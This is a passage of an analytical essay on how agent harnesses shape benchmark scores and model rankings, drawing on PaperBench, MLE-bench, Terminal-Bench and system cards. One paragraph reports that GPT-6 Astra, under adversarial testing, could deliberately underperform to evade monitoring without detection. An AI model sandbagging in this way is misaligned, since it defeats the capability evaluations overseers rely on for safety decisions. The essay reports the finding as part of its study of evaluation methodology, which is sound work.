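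Defenders of minimal harnesses reply that a plain shell gives no model much of an advantage. Terminal-Bench describes Terminus as "intentionally simple so as not to bias performance" towards any model, and the independent tester Vals AI uses a harness with only a bash tool for the same reason. This is plausible, since every model that can program has seen a lot of shell text. But it implies that two minimal harnesses should rank models in roughly the same order, and Scale Labs and CAIS got opposite orders on the same 731 tasks. In Scale Labs' runs with mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9%. In CAIS's runs with another minimal harness, they scored 50.5% and 56.7%.

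The harness may not fully explain the different results. CAIS hid the projects' version history and blocked access to GitHub after finding that agents could look up the real fix. It also stopped each run after 100 minutes, and the model settings may not have matched. Still, two readers who each trusted a different minimal harness would have confidently reached opposite conclusions about which model was better.

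Even a very small harness determines what form the model's replies must take and how much of its earlier work the model can see. Limiting what the model can see can lower its score substantially. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, in the benchmark's provider-neutral harness, which treated all models alike but did not keep their hidden reasoning from one call to the next. With an adapter that did keep it, the model scored 99.9%, as Buntz reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is not a machine learning benchmark, but long machine learning runs also depend on whether the model can use its earlier reasoning.

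A standard harness is therefore most reliable for comparing versions of one model, or models whose scores differ by much more than the interactions between model and harness that studies have found. Another reasonable harness could reverse a five-point gap between models from rival companies.

### Elicitation and the best available harness

A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous needs to find out what a determined user could get the model to do, and a test in a poor harness may miss that. A fair comparison is of little use for this purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, calls for additional safeguards when a model reaches the levels of ability it labels High and Critical. If an evaluation understates the model's ability, the company may release it without those safeguards.

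Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. It includes improving prompts, adding tools, giving the model more time and letting it make several attempts. The quantity they want is the highest score that the model could reach in any practical harness. They can try only some of the possibilities, so apart from chance they get a lower bound:

$$\max_{H \in \text{tried}} B(M,H) \;\le\; \max_{H} B(M,H).$$

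A high score therefore shows that the model has the ability, provided the test was sound, while a low score may mean only that nobody found the right harness.

On this view, it is natural to test a model in its developer's own product. OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for agentic coding in Codex, and updated the Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra to speed up computer use. When a company develops a model and harness together, testing the model in a different harness measures a combination that few customers will use.

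OpenAI also credits the model with abilities that depend on its surroundings. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the Critical level in cybersecurity by what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". This makes sense for a release decision, because users and attackers can add tools later and the company cannot assume they will choose ineffective ones.

A better harness cannot correct for a model that deliberately holds back. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI presents this as a result under adversarial conditions, so it does not show that Astra held back in ordinary tests. But because a model could do this, trying many harnesses does not guarantee a good estimate of its ability.

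### Two models change places on PaperBench

PaperBench, for example, asks agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference, writing all the code from scratch. A language model grades each attempt against a detailed rubric, and the score is the weighted share of requirements that the attempt meets. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran six models on the benchmark in a harness called BasicAgent, which gave them a shell, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. Each run could last up to 12 hours, but the model could end it earlier.

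Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended early, with a message that it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve. The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop early and prompted the model to work in small steps. They tested three of the models in it.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 18.8% |
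| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | 5.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led o1 by 7.8 points in BasicAgent and trailed it by 8.3 in IterativeAgent. The standard errors are all 0.8 points or less, so variation between repeated runs does not explain the reversal. Averaged over the two harnesses, the models are almost equal. For these two models, the interaction formula from the first section gives o1 in IterativeAgent

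$$24.4 - 18.8 - 20.25 + 18.675 \approx 4.0$$

points more than the averages predict. The model effects differ by only a quarter of a point. Almost everything that a reader would take from either column as a difference between the models is interaction. The harness also mattered much more to o1 than extra time did: an extended limit of 36 hours raised its score in IterativeAgent only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

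The two ways of crediting the model give different winners here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher with BasicAgent as the fixed harness, but o1 leads by 24.4% to 21.0% when each model is run with the best harness found for it. Starace and colleagues used BasicAgent for their main results. In their abstract, they name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best-performing tested agent, with 21.0%, although their second experiment produced a higher score.

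IterativeAgent removed the option to stop early and also changed the prompts, so the experiment does not show which change hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts seem the more likely cause, because the model had seldom stopped early and had little to gain from losing that option. Starace and colleagues thought the prompts suited OpenAI's o-series models. They suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might beat o1's IterativeAgent score if BasicAgent were changed only to prevent early stopping. They did not report testing this, so the models' ranking could change again with a third harness.

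### What system cards disclose about the harness

A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's cards include machine learning tests because its framework covers AI self-improvement. For example, *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, reports results on MLE-bench-30, a set of 30 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, and PaperBench-10, a set of ten papers.

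For MLE-bench-30, OpenAI writes that it gave the agent a virtual environment, a GPU, the data and the instructions. The agent had 24 hours, or up to 100 in some experiments. OpenAI measures the medal rate as "pass@1 or pass@n". Pass@1 allows a single attempt, while pass@n counts a competition if any of $n$ attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher. For PaperBench-10, OpenAI specifies one attempt, Extra High reasoning effort and no web browsing. It does not name the harness in either description.

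The omission matters because OpenAI uses these results, along with two other evaluations, to rule out that GPT-5.2-Codex has reached the High level of self-improvement, which it equates with the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. The strength of that conclusion depends on how hard OpenAI tried to make the model succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on MLE-bench-30, but scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on PaperBench-10. The newer model may be weaker at Kaggle problems, or the unnamed harness may have suited it less well.

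OpenAI gives more detail about an outside test in the same card. The security company Irregular allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per hacking challenge and used "techniques designed to maximize performance". Irregular ran the model through OpenAI's Responses API at the highest reasoning setting, with automatic compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session. The description omits what the techniques were and how many Irregular tried.

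The newer cards still state conclusions about the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the family's three models reached High in self-improvement. In September's card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that safety benchmark scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because graders, datasets and other measurement details change. The same caution applies to agent tests, where a change of harness can move a score by more than ten points.

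### Unequal and unreported effort

When evaluators look for the best harness for each model, they may search harder for one model than for another. A fixed harness avoids this problem. Companies know their own models best and can spend months developing products around them, while an outside tester may spend only an afternoon on a rival's model. PaperBench shows that this kind of bias can be unintentional. OpenAI's staff wrote prompts that helped two OpenAI models and harmed Anthropic's, and they reported the problem themselves.

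Cost limits the search too. Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 in IterativeAgent cost $400 in model fees and $66 to grade. Three attempts at each of the 20 papers would therefore cost about $28,000 for one model in one harness. Few evaluators would pay that for each of ten harnesses, and those who could would probably spend it on the model they cared about most.

More effort can also make a score too high. If an evaluator tries twenty configurations on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck, as it is when an agent gets feedback from the test set. Epoch AI advised against a custom harness for each model because of this risk. The usual remedy is to tune the harness on other tasks and then run the chosen version once on the test. PaperBench has two extra papers for development, which are enough to find bugs but very few for comparing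 prompts.

These problems affect rankings most. If one model has had months of elicitation and another an afternoon, a higher score for the first is weak evidence that it is more capable. Claims that a model can do something are much less affected, because a model that needed extensive elicitation to succeed has still shown that it can. Among claims about a single model, the most vulnerable are claims that it cannot do something. A company relies on such a claim when it decides that a model needs no further safeguards. To support the claim, it would have to disclose at least the harness, the budget and how many alternatives it tried. Starace and colleagues made no such claim, and wrote that they did not believe their results represented the upper limit of the models' capabilities.

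## The case for crediting the whole system

On PaperBench, o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one harness and lost to it in another. Evaluators could respond by looking for a fairer harness, by looking for the best harness for each model, or by accepting that each score describes a model and a harness together. Zhang and colleagues, who supplied the notation $B(M,H)$, make the most developed argument for the third option.

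### Three readings of one number

A reader could take MLEvolve's 61.33% on MLE-bench as a measure of Gemini 3 Pro, of the field's progress, or of how well MLEvolve works with that model. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the last reading is well defined. Anyone who runs the same system under the same conditions should get a similar score. Gemini 3 Pro, however, has no single score. Leeroo, which also relies mostly on it, reached only 50.67%, even though its harness used test results to decide when to stop. The rise in top scores since 2024 reflects better models, better harnesses and faster GPUs.

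Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much the choice of reading matters on 22 agent benchmarks. They used a reliability coefficient, which is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between whatever the benchmark is ranking. For fixed combinations of model and harness it was between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. For models it was between 0.148 and 0.841. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses, the coefficient for models is

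$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{TM}^2/n_T+\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H+\sigma_e^2/(n_T n_H)}.$$

The four variances come from the models themselves, tasks that suit particular models, harnesses that suit particular models, and everything else. Adding tasks does not change the model-harness term, $\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H$. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

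Part of the gap between systems and models follows from the definitions, because a good fit between model and harness counts as signal when someone is choosing a system but as error when someone is ranking models. The estimates for models are also uncertain, since many of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. Even so, a leaderboard can evidently show which system is best without showing which model is best.

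### The harness closes the loop

Zhang and colleagues explain this with control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. Let $s_t$ be the agent's full context and stored memory at step $t$. The harness selects from it the text that the model will see, $c(s_t)$, and the model replies with an action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{C}_H(s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

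Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $o_t$ is the result of the action, and $\mathcal{C}_H$ is the part of the harness that updates the record. Suppose a training script for the retina task runs out of GPU memory. The model can fix the script only if the harness returns the error. The model keeps no state between calls, so it can avoid the same mistake an hour later only if the error, or a note about it, is still in the context.

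Zhang and colleagues define three quantities that they consider properties of the harness. A run is stable if its expected distance from the goal never grows. Context drift is the statistical divergence between the current context and the initial one. Control lag is the number of steps between when an error is detected and when a correction reaches the model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that only two designs allow a valid comparison of models. Evaluators can run every model in one harness, which gives a ranking for that harness alone. Or they can use a crossed design, with at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, and report how often the ranking changes between harnesses. In both designs evaluators must disclose the harness, and Zhang and colleagues propose a standard form for this, called a Harness Card. The argument covers only long tasks and models of similar ability,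 since a much stronger model would probably win in any harness.

One objection is that separating a model from its harness is artificial, because people always deploy a model inside one. Zhang and colleagues reply that a company deploying an agent should judge the whole system, but that a comparison of models has to isolate the model's contribution. This is a good answer, and it makes their position milder than it first appears. They think models can be compared, but not when each has only one score and each score comes from a different, undisclosed harness.

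### What the control theory proves

The control theory adds little to the measurements so far. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate stability, drift or lag in their own experiment. They propose a stress test that would shuffle the retrieved context and slightly alter numbers in tool outputs to see how much the agent's results change, but they have not run it.

The theory's equations also don't support all of its claims. The next state depends on $a_t$, which the model chooses, so stability depends on the model as well as the harness. Drift does too, because the model writes much of the context. Drift may even penalise progress, since a context full of useful validation scores is far from the original task description.

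Control lag belongs to the harness, but only because the definition stops counting when the correction reaches the model, which may not act on it. In a separate study, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o 30 times on a task that involved downloading numbered pages of data. Every run began with a request for page 0, which the service rejected because the pages started at 1. In 14 runs GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up. The error message contributed to the failures because it marked the request as worth retrying. But the harness and the message were the same in all 30 runs, so the difference came from what the model did with the feedback.

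The theory doesn't predict whether a better harness will bring models' scores closer together, either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the scores were closest in the middle harness and furthest apart in the most elaborate one. For now, the control theory is more useful as a list of things to measure than as evidence about where scores come from.

### How many decisions the harness takes

The page-number runs come from ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect simulated trade records from a deliberately unreliable service. An agent must retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit what remains. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used ComtradeBench to move decisions between harness and model while keeping the tasks and tools the same, although it is not a machine learning benchmark. They define three levels.

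| Level | What the harness does | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetches every page, cleans the data and submits it | Fills in a template | All models tie |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Chooses whether to retry or skip after an error | No model skipped in 120 runs, so the choice revealed nothing |
| L2 | Only passes on the model's tool calls | Everything else, including writing out the cleaned records | Average scores from 0.000 to 0.974 |

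At L0 the harness makes every decision that could affect the score, so a better model cannot raise it. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test on a task with duplicate records, seven models submitted identical files at L0. At L2, four of them scored a perfect 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and two scored zero. The benchmark's original grader also made such differences harder to see, because it checked the format of a submission and the agent's own report of its work. The L2 scores given here come from comparing the submitted records with the correct ones.

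Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that if a benchmark is presented as measuring certain decisions, the harness must leave those decisions to the model. Otherwise, the evaluators should either let the model make them or label the score as the system's performance.

AIDE falls between L0 and L2 because the model supplies the ideas, but the harness makes some choices that an engineer would normally make, such as which attempt to build on. By this rule, an AIDE score can be evidence of how well a model writes and improves machine learning programs, but credit for managing a day of research belongs to the whole system.

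Leaving everything to the model can also distort a score. Llama 3.3 70B fetched about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, where it had to write out the records itself. On a task with 750 records, output length limits would have capped any model's score at 0.26 or 0.46, depending on the model's limit. The researchers have reassigned decisions only on their own benchmark, so nobody knows how strongly the three levels would affect scores on MLE-bench.

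### One model in nine harnesses

In *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), staff at the software company Tessl make a similar case about programming. They collected nine entries from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard that all used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Harness | Developer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | ForgeCode | 79.8% |
| Capy | Capy | 75.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | KRAFTON AI | 74.7% |
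| TongAgents | Bigai | 71.9% |
| Droid | Factory | 69.9% |
| Crux | Roam | 66.9% |
| Mux | Coder | 66.5% |
| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench | 62.9% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 58.0% |

The best and worst harnesses are 21.8 points apart. Anthropic's own product came last, so a model does not always score highest in its developer's harness. The reference harness, Terminus 2, was second to last. Gorinova and colleagues conclude that anyone who compares two ordinary leaderboard scores is "comparing two systems, not two models".

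The table doesn't show that the harness code caused the whole spread. As Gorinova and colleagues point out, a developer can change how much reasoning a model does without changing its name or the agent's code. Some teams may also have tuned their harnesses on the benchmark's public tasks.

Gorinova and colleagues extend the system beyond a single agent to include a "system harness", the outer software that divides a goal into tasks, sends these to agents and checks the results. The checks range from tests that take seconds to customer complaints that arrive weeks later. Benchmarks usually keep this harness fixed and report one number for everything inside it, which does little to help developers find the part that failed. Gorinova and colleagues want each submission to record the versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, and to include at least one test that changes something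 other than the model. They also want individual components tested separately.

They agree with the objection that end-to-end scores reflect real use, and reasonably object only to using nothing else and to crediting the result to the model. Their answer on cost is weaker, because they say that wrong attributions cost more than extra tests but give no estimate. Even on MLE-bench Lite, three runs of one extra configuration would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, which many university groups could not afford.

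### Whether better models take over the harness's work

Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, in reply to the view that the choice of harness might stop mattering if models learn to manage their own context and recover from errors. Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them, and automated tuning of a harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

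This shows that harnesses still affect scores, but a growing product may contain features that the model no longer needs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. They correctly count this as a harness effect, but it came from removing tools.

ComtradeBench provides more direct evidence. The four models that scored 1.000 at L2 did the retrying and cleaning as well as the harness had at L0, while the older GPT-4o often failed, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that an agent's response to errors "does not improve when the model is upgraded" is too strong.

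*Harness-Bench* ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 workplace tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Qwen3.8-27B scored from 25.9 to 65.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on average, scored from 66.5 to 73.1. But the share of tasks that Sol completed in full ranged from 23% to 32%. The study ran each combination only once, and it compared different models, not successive versions of one.

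Better models seem to take over some of the harness's decisions, but they still depend on the harness to supply the context for each call. That may matter much more over a 24-hour machine learning run than in a short download task.

### Predicting combinations nobody has run

If a score belonged only to one exact combination, it would be useless to someone who wanted to put a new model in an old harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested whether scores carry over. They borrowed a method from school exams that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question. In their version, an agent's ability is the sum of a model part and a harness part:

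$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_h-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ and $\theta_h$ are the abilities of the model and harness and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the task. They hid the results of some combinations whose model and harness both appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicted them. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula gave a random success a higher probability than a random failure 93.0% of the time. Using only each task's average success rate gave 85.2%, and fitting the method to all the data, including the hidden results, gave 94.9%.

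Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added a term for the particular pair of model and harness and predicted overall scores. For 36 unseen combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 7.4 points, slightly worse than the 7.2 from simply averaging the same model's scores in other harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the errors were 4.1 points with the pair term and 4.9 with the simple average. So scores carry over to new combinations, and knowing the model accounts for most of this. This is evidence against the strongest form of the whole-system view, although both benchmarks test programming and terminal work, not machine learning research.

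Zhang and colleagues dispute the claim that interactions are small, reporting that adding one search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. But by their own figures the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, and an additive formula predicts nearly equal gains. Such gains could reverse the order of two models only if their scores were almost tied or if just one of them had the tool.

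Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, provide better evidence for interactions. In six of nine comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two harnesses differed significantly depending on which of two models they used. For example, an agent from the company EPAM did better than Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also report that an additive formula explains 98.9% of the variation among 20 combinations, but this is weak evidence for additivity because a formula with 16 free parameters was bound to fit 20 scores closely.

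The EPAM example also shows that the names of the agent and the model may not be enough to identify a system. Three submissions of EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Bulut likewise found that repeated submissions with the same labels differed by more than measurement error would explain. Some of what looks like interaction between agent and model may therefore come from unrecorded changes in version, prompt or budget.

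Predictions get much worse when the data includes only the model or only the harness. In those cases, Bulut's average error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks. A short test of 25 tasks, each chosen based on the results so far, was enough to estimate a full SWE-bench Verified score to within 3.2 points on average. But even a four-point error is too large to separate the leading models, whose scores are often closer than that. Ge and colleagues also warn that the additive formula may stop working as companies train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

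## The case for separating purpose-built research agents from general coding assistants

Ge and colleagues could predict how well an untested combination of model and harness would perform, but only on tasks that other agents had already attempted. A company with its own data also wants to know whether a system that wins medals on Kaggle will do well on problems from outside Kaggle. This is the main reason to record how general a system is. Developers who build a harness for Kaggle competitions can build whatever works there into its code and prompts, so a high score shows mainly that the system is good at Kaggle. The same score from an unmodified coding assistant supports a broader claim, because nobody prepared it for the test.

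### Levels of generality

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, had an accuracy of 35.8%, over ten points more than the runner-up. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This would stop working if Reddit changed its addresses and would fail on most other websites. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the design made sense for STeP's developers, who were studying tasks known in advance, but object that a company choosing a web agent would read 35.8% as a measure of how well STeP uses the web.

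"AI Agents That Matter" defines four levels of generality and argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out data should differ from what its developers can see. The paper then counts how many of 17 benchmarks had makers who held back the right data or planned to.

| Level | What the benchmark is meant to measure | What its makers should hold back | Benchmarks that passed |
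|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task on one kind of data, such as US grade-school maths problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight after the website changes its layout | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
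| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

MLE-bench, which came out later that year, holds back test answers but no whole competitions. If developers tuned a harness on those competitions, a good score therefore supports only a claim at the lowest level. A claim about machine learning engineering in general would need competitions the developers have never seen. An assistant whose developers did not use MLE-bench comes close to meeting this condition because every competition is new to its harness, although its model's training data may include material about them.

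Kapoor and colleagues would rather benchmark makers held back tasks than have anyone inspect each agent for shortcuts. If MLE-bench had enough secret competitions, labeling agents as purpose-built or general would matter much less, because an overfitted harness would score lower on those competitions. The label is a weaker substitute for held-out tasks because readers can learn from it that a score may be too high, but not by how much.

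The discount probably varies a lot. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most agents scored 10% to 30% lower, in relative terms, in a general setting than in domain-specific ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7.0% on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% on reasoning tasks. These figures compare settings rather than harnesses, so they aren't a valid correction for an MLE-bench score.

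### Testing a model and choosing a product

Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish model evaluation, which helps researchers find out what makes a model better, from downstream evaluation, which helps a company decide what to use in a product. The two can conflict, as they do in NovelQA, a test of questions about novels. NovelQA gives a model the whole novel followed by all the questions at once. Real users would ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the novel again for each. Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up a few relevant passages for each question instead was about as accurate. It cost half as much on NovelQA, but less than a twentieth as much in realistic use.

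Specialisation in a machine learning agent matters differently for the two purposes. Advice about Kaggle in the harness makes it harder for a researcher to compare models. A company whose problems resemble Kaggle competitions may want that advice, and will care more about the system's cost and availability. A record for both readers has to describe the specialisation without treating it as a fault.

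### Two ways to describe an agent

The MLE-bench leaderboard has no column showing whether an agent is purpose-built or general, but other benchmarks offer examples to follow. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. For most benchmarks they used what they call task-specific harnesses. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts written for CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. They also built a "Generalist" harness, which uses the same tools and prompts for every task, and ran it on three of the benchmarks.

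"Generalist" here means that the setup stayed the same across benchmarks. "Task-specific" is much less precise, because it covers very different kinds of specialisation. HAL applies it to SWE-agent because of the agent's special interface for editing code, but Deng and colleagues used SWE-agent as the common harness for every model on SWE-bench Pro. HAL also applied the label to a harness for TAU-bench, a customer service test, whose prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after the runs and discarded the results.

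HAL's later entries are harder to classify. Its page *CORE-Bench Hard* credits a record result to "an updated scaffold that uses Claude Code", submitted by Nicholas Carlini, but HAL lists the agent only as *Claude Code*, so readers can't tell from the name what Carlini added. HAL has tested Claude Code only on this benchmark, so its results are no evidence that the system is general. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* provides such evidence by running each pair of agent and model on six benchmarks. This is more convincing than a developer's description, but adding MLE-bench to such a set would be expensive.

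*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of seven machine learning tasks, such as classifying images or forecasting a time series, each with a limit of 40 to 120 minutes on one GPU. It takes a plainer approach, listing the command-line tool, model, provider and run dates for each agent. One entry reads "Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic, 17–18 April". The benchmark did not need a generality label because all seven agents used Claude Code, Codex CLI or OpenCode and received the same prompt, task file and rules.

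The dates matter because a name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice. They also found that OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other providers, could supply versions of a model compressed to different degrees under the same name. Three of the seven agents in 1GC-7RC ran through OpenRouter.

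### Four cases on the boundary

HASTE, the agent from *Why Solve It Twice?*, combines a purpose-built research harness with a general coding assistant. The harness studies the dataset, tries three different approaches, refines the best for up to 20 rounds and the runner-up for up to six, and then tests whether combining the strongest programs helps. It carries out these steps by starting Claude Code from the command line.

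HASTE also learns from the benchmark. After each competition, a language model writes down what worked and what failed. An orchestrator then rewrites the more widely useful lessons as general or domain skills, leaving out the names of competitions. The harness uses hand-made tags to sort MLE-bench competitions into domains. When HASTE returned to the competitions it had failed, it loaded the general and domain skills but not its notes on each competition. This reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out, because a lesson from the failed attempt could have been rewritten as a general or domain skill. HASTE kept the nine medals from its first pass and retried only the 13 failures, earning medals in eight of them. Some of that gain could have come from the second attempt alone.

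A general assistant with a file of machine learning advice is a milder version of the same thing, and the file's contents can make a large difference. In a test on eight competitions, HASTE won five medals with no skills, five with all 159 skills in its prompt, and eight with only the skills that matched the task. The matching skills included notes from earlier work on the same competition, so the test partly measures the benefit of having seen the problem before. It was also a single run of eight tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

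It also matters whether the file came from the benchmark or from the team entering the agent. In *AstaBench*, a collection of tests for scientific research agents, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark should give every agent complete instructions, the tools it needs and a way to submit its answer. By that standard, the task file in 1GC-7RC doesn't make Claude Code more specialized, because all the agents received it. But if one team adds its own tips on winning Kaggle competitions, those tips are part of that team's system.

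Malena, the thin loop that Brilliantov and colleagues put around OpenCode, is harder to judge. The tools they added contain no machine learning knowledge, and a benchmark could reasonably supply them to everyone. But they arrived at Malena by comparing several designs on MLE-bench tasks, and that kind of selection can raise the score of even a very simple harness. They also tested Malena on NatureBench, a set of scientific research tasks, which is a good check for this effect.

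The model can also be specialised. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, on machine learning work. Their training tasks included 154 they built from old Kaggle competitions and 134 from MLE-Dojo, and they removed any overlap with MLE-bench. In the last stage of training, the model earned a reward of about 1 for a bronze or silver medal, about 2 for gold, and a negative reward for a submission without a medal. Run in Claude Code, the trained model won medals in 69.7% of the Lite competitions, compared with 42.4% for the original.

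Both of these runs would count as general in a record that described only the harness. Since Du and colleagues removed the overlapping competitions, 69.7% is fair evidence of how MLExpert would do in other Kaggle contests. The evidence about work outside Kaggle is weaker. On ten NatureBench tasks, MLExpert clearly beat the published result on five but did not clearly beat the original model on any, and Du and colleagues had also trained it on tasks made from other papers in the same family of journals.

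### One label or five facts

People also mean different things by "specialised". *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by a researcher at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, calls the two assistants "specialized scaffolds". They are specialised in that each company builds its assistant around its own models, whereas HAL's label refers to specialisation by task.

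A finer scale would not solve this. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme that divided systems into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. These levels describe what an agent can do better than the earlier scheme did, but a single position on a scale cannot show that HASTE and MLExpert are each specialised in one part and general in another.

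The alternative is to record separately what the harness was designed for, whether anyone tuned it on this benchmark, whether it contains task knowledge, whether the model was trained for such tasks, and whether the public can use the system unchanged. The table applies both schemes to three systems that all run Claude Code.

| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on 1GC-7RC | HASTE with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on MLE-bench Lite | MLExpert in Claude Code, on MLE-bench Lite |
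|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-way label** | General coding assistant | Purpose-built research agent | General coding assistant |
| **Harness designed for** | Programming | Kaggle competitions | Programming |
| **Tuned on this benchmark** | Very unlikely: the runs came before the paper | Yes: skills and tags from its competitions | No sign of it |
| **Task knowledge in the harness** | Only the instructions all agents received | Yes: lessons from earlier competitions | None reported |
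| **Model trained for such tasks** | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, on other competitions |
| **Public can use it unchanged** | Yes | Claude Code and the model, yes; the rest unclear | Claude Code, yes; the model unclear |

The two-way label groups MLExpert with ordinary Claude Code, although MLExpert's training added 27 points to its medal rate. It also hides what HASTE has in common with the other two. Reporting the facts separately shows that HASTE's specialisation is in its pipeline and skills, and MLExpert's is in its weights.

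Bragg and colleagues already use a scheme of this kind. For each type of agent, they record which task its developers optimised it for, whether its code is open and whether it used the benchmark's standard tools. They list the task for two agents, ReAct and Smolagents Coder, as "None (general)", but the two differ in their tools. The scheme does not record how the model was trained, although that training may have affected the results. GPT-5 did much better than older models in the plain ReAct loop but worse in several of their specialised agents, and they suspect that OpenAI had tuned it for ReAct-style work.

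A two-way label is still useful because it is short. Many readers only want to know whether they could get the same result with a tool they already have, and few will study five extra columns. A leaderboard could offer them a filter that shows only systems the public can use unchanged, and keep the extra columns for anyone who needs them.

The harder problem is that developers may not know or reveal all the answers. Outsiders can usually tell from the documentation what a harness was designed for, and they can try to obtain the system. But they mostly have to take the developer's word on tuning and on the model's training data, which are the biggest factors in how well a score will carry over to new problems. Reports therefore have to allow "unknown" as an answer, and readers should not treat it as a "no".

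## How much of a score belongs to the harness

Recording how a developer specialised a harness is only worthwhile if harnesses make a real difference to scores. In results published in 2026, the harness accounted for between 5% and 88% of the variation in success rates. These estimates differ mainly because the researchers compared different ranges of models and harnesses, and the share due to either one depends on how much the other varies.

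### Three models in three harnesses

The highest figure comes from the experiment Zhang and colleagues ran to support their control-theory argument. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in each of three harnesses they had built. They ran every combination on all the tasks twice, with at most 50 steps per attempt.

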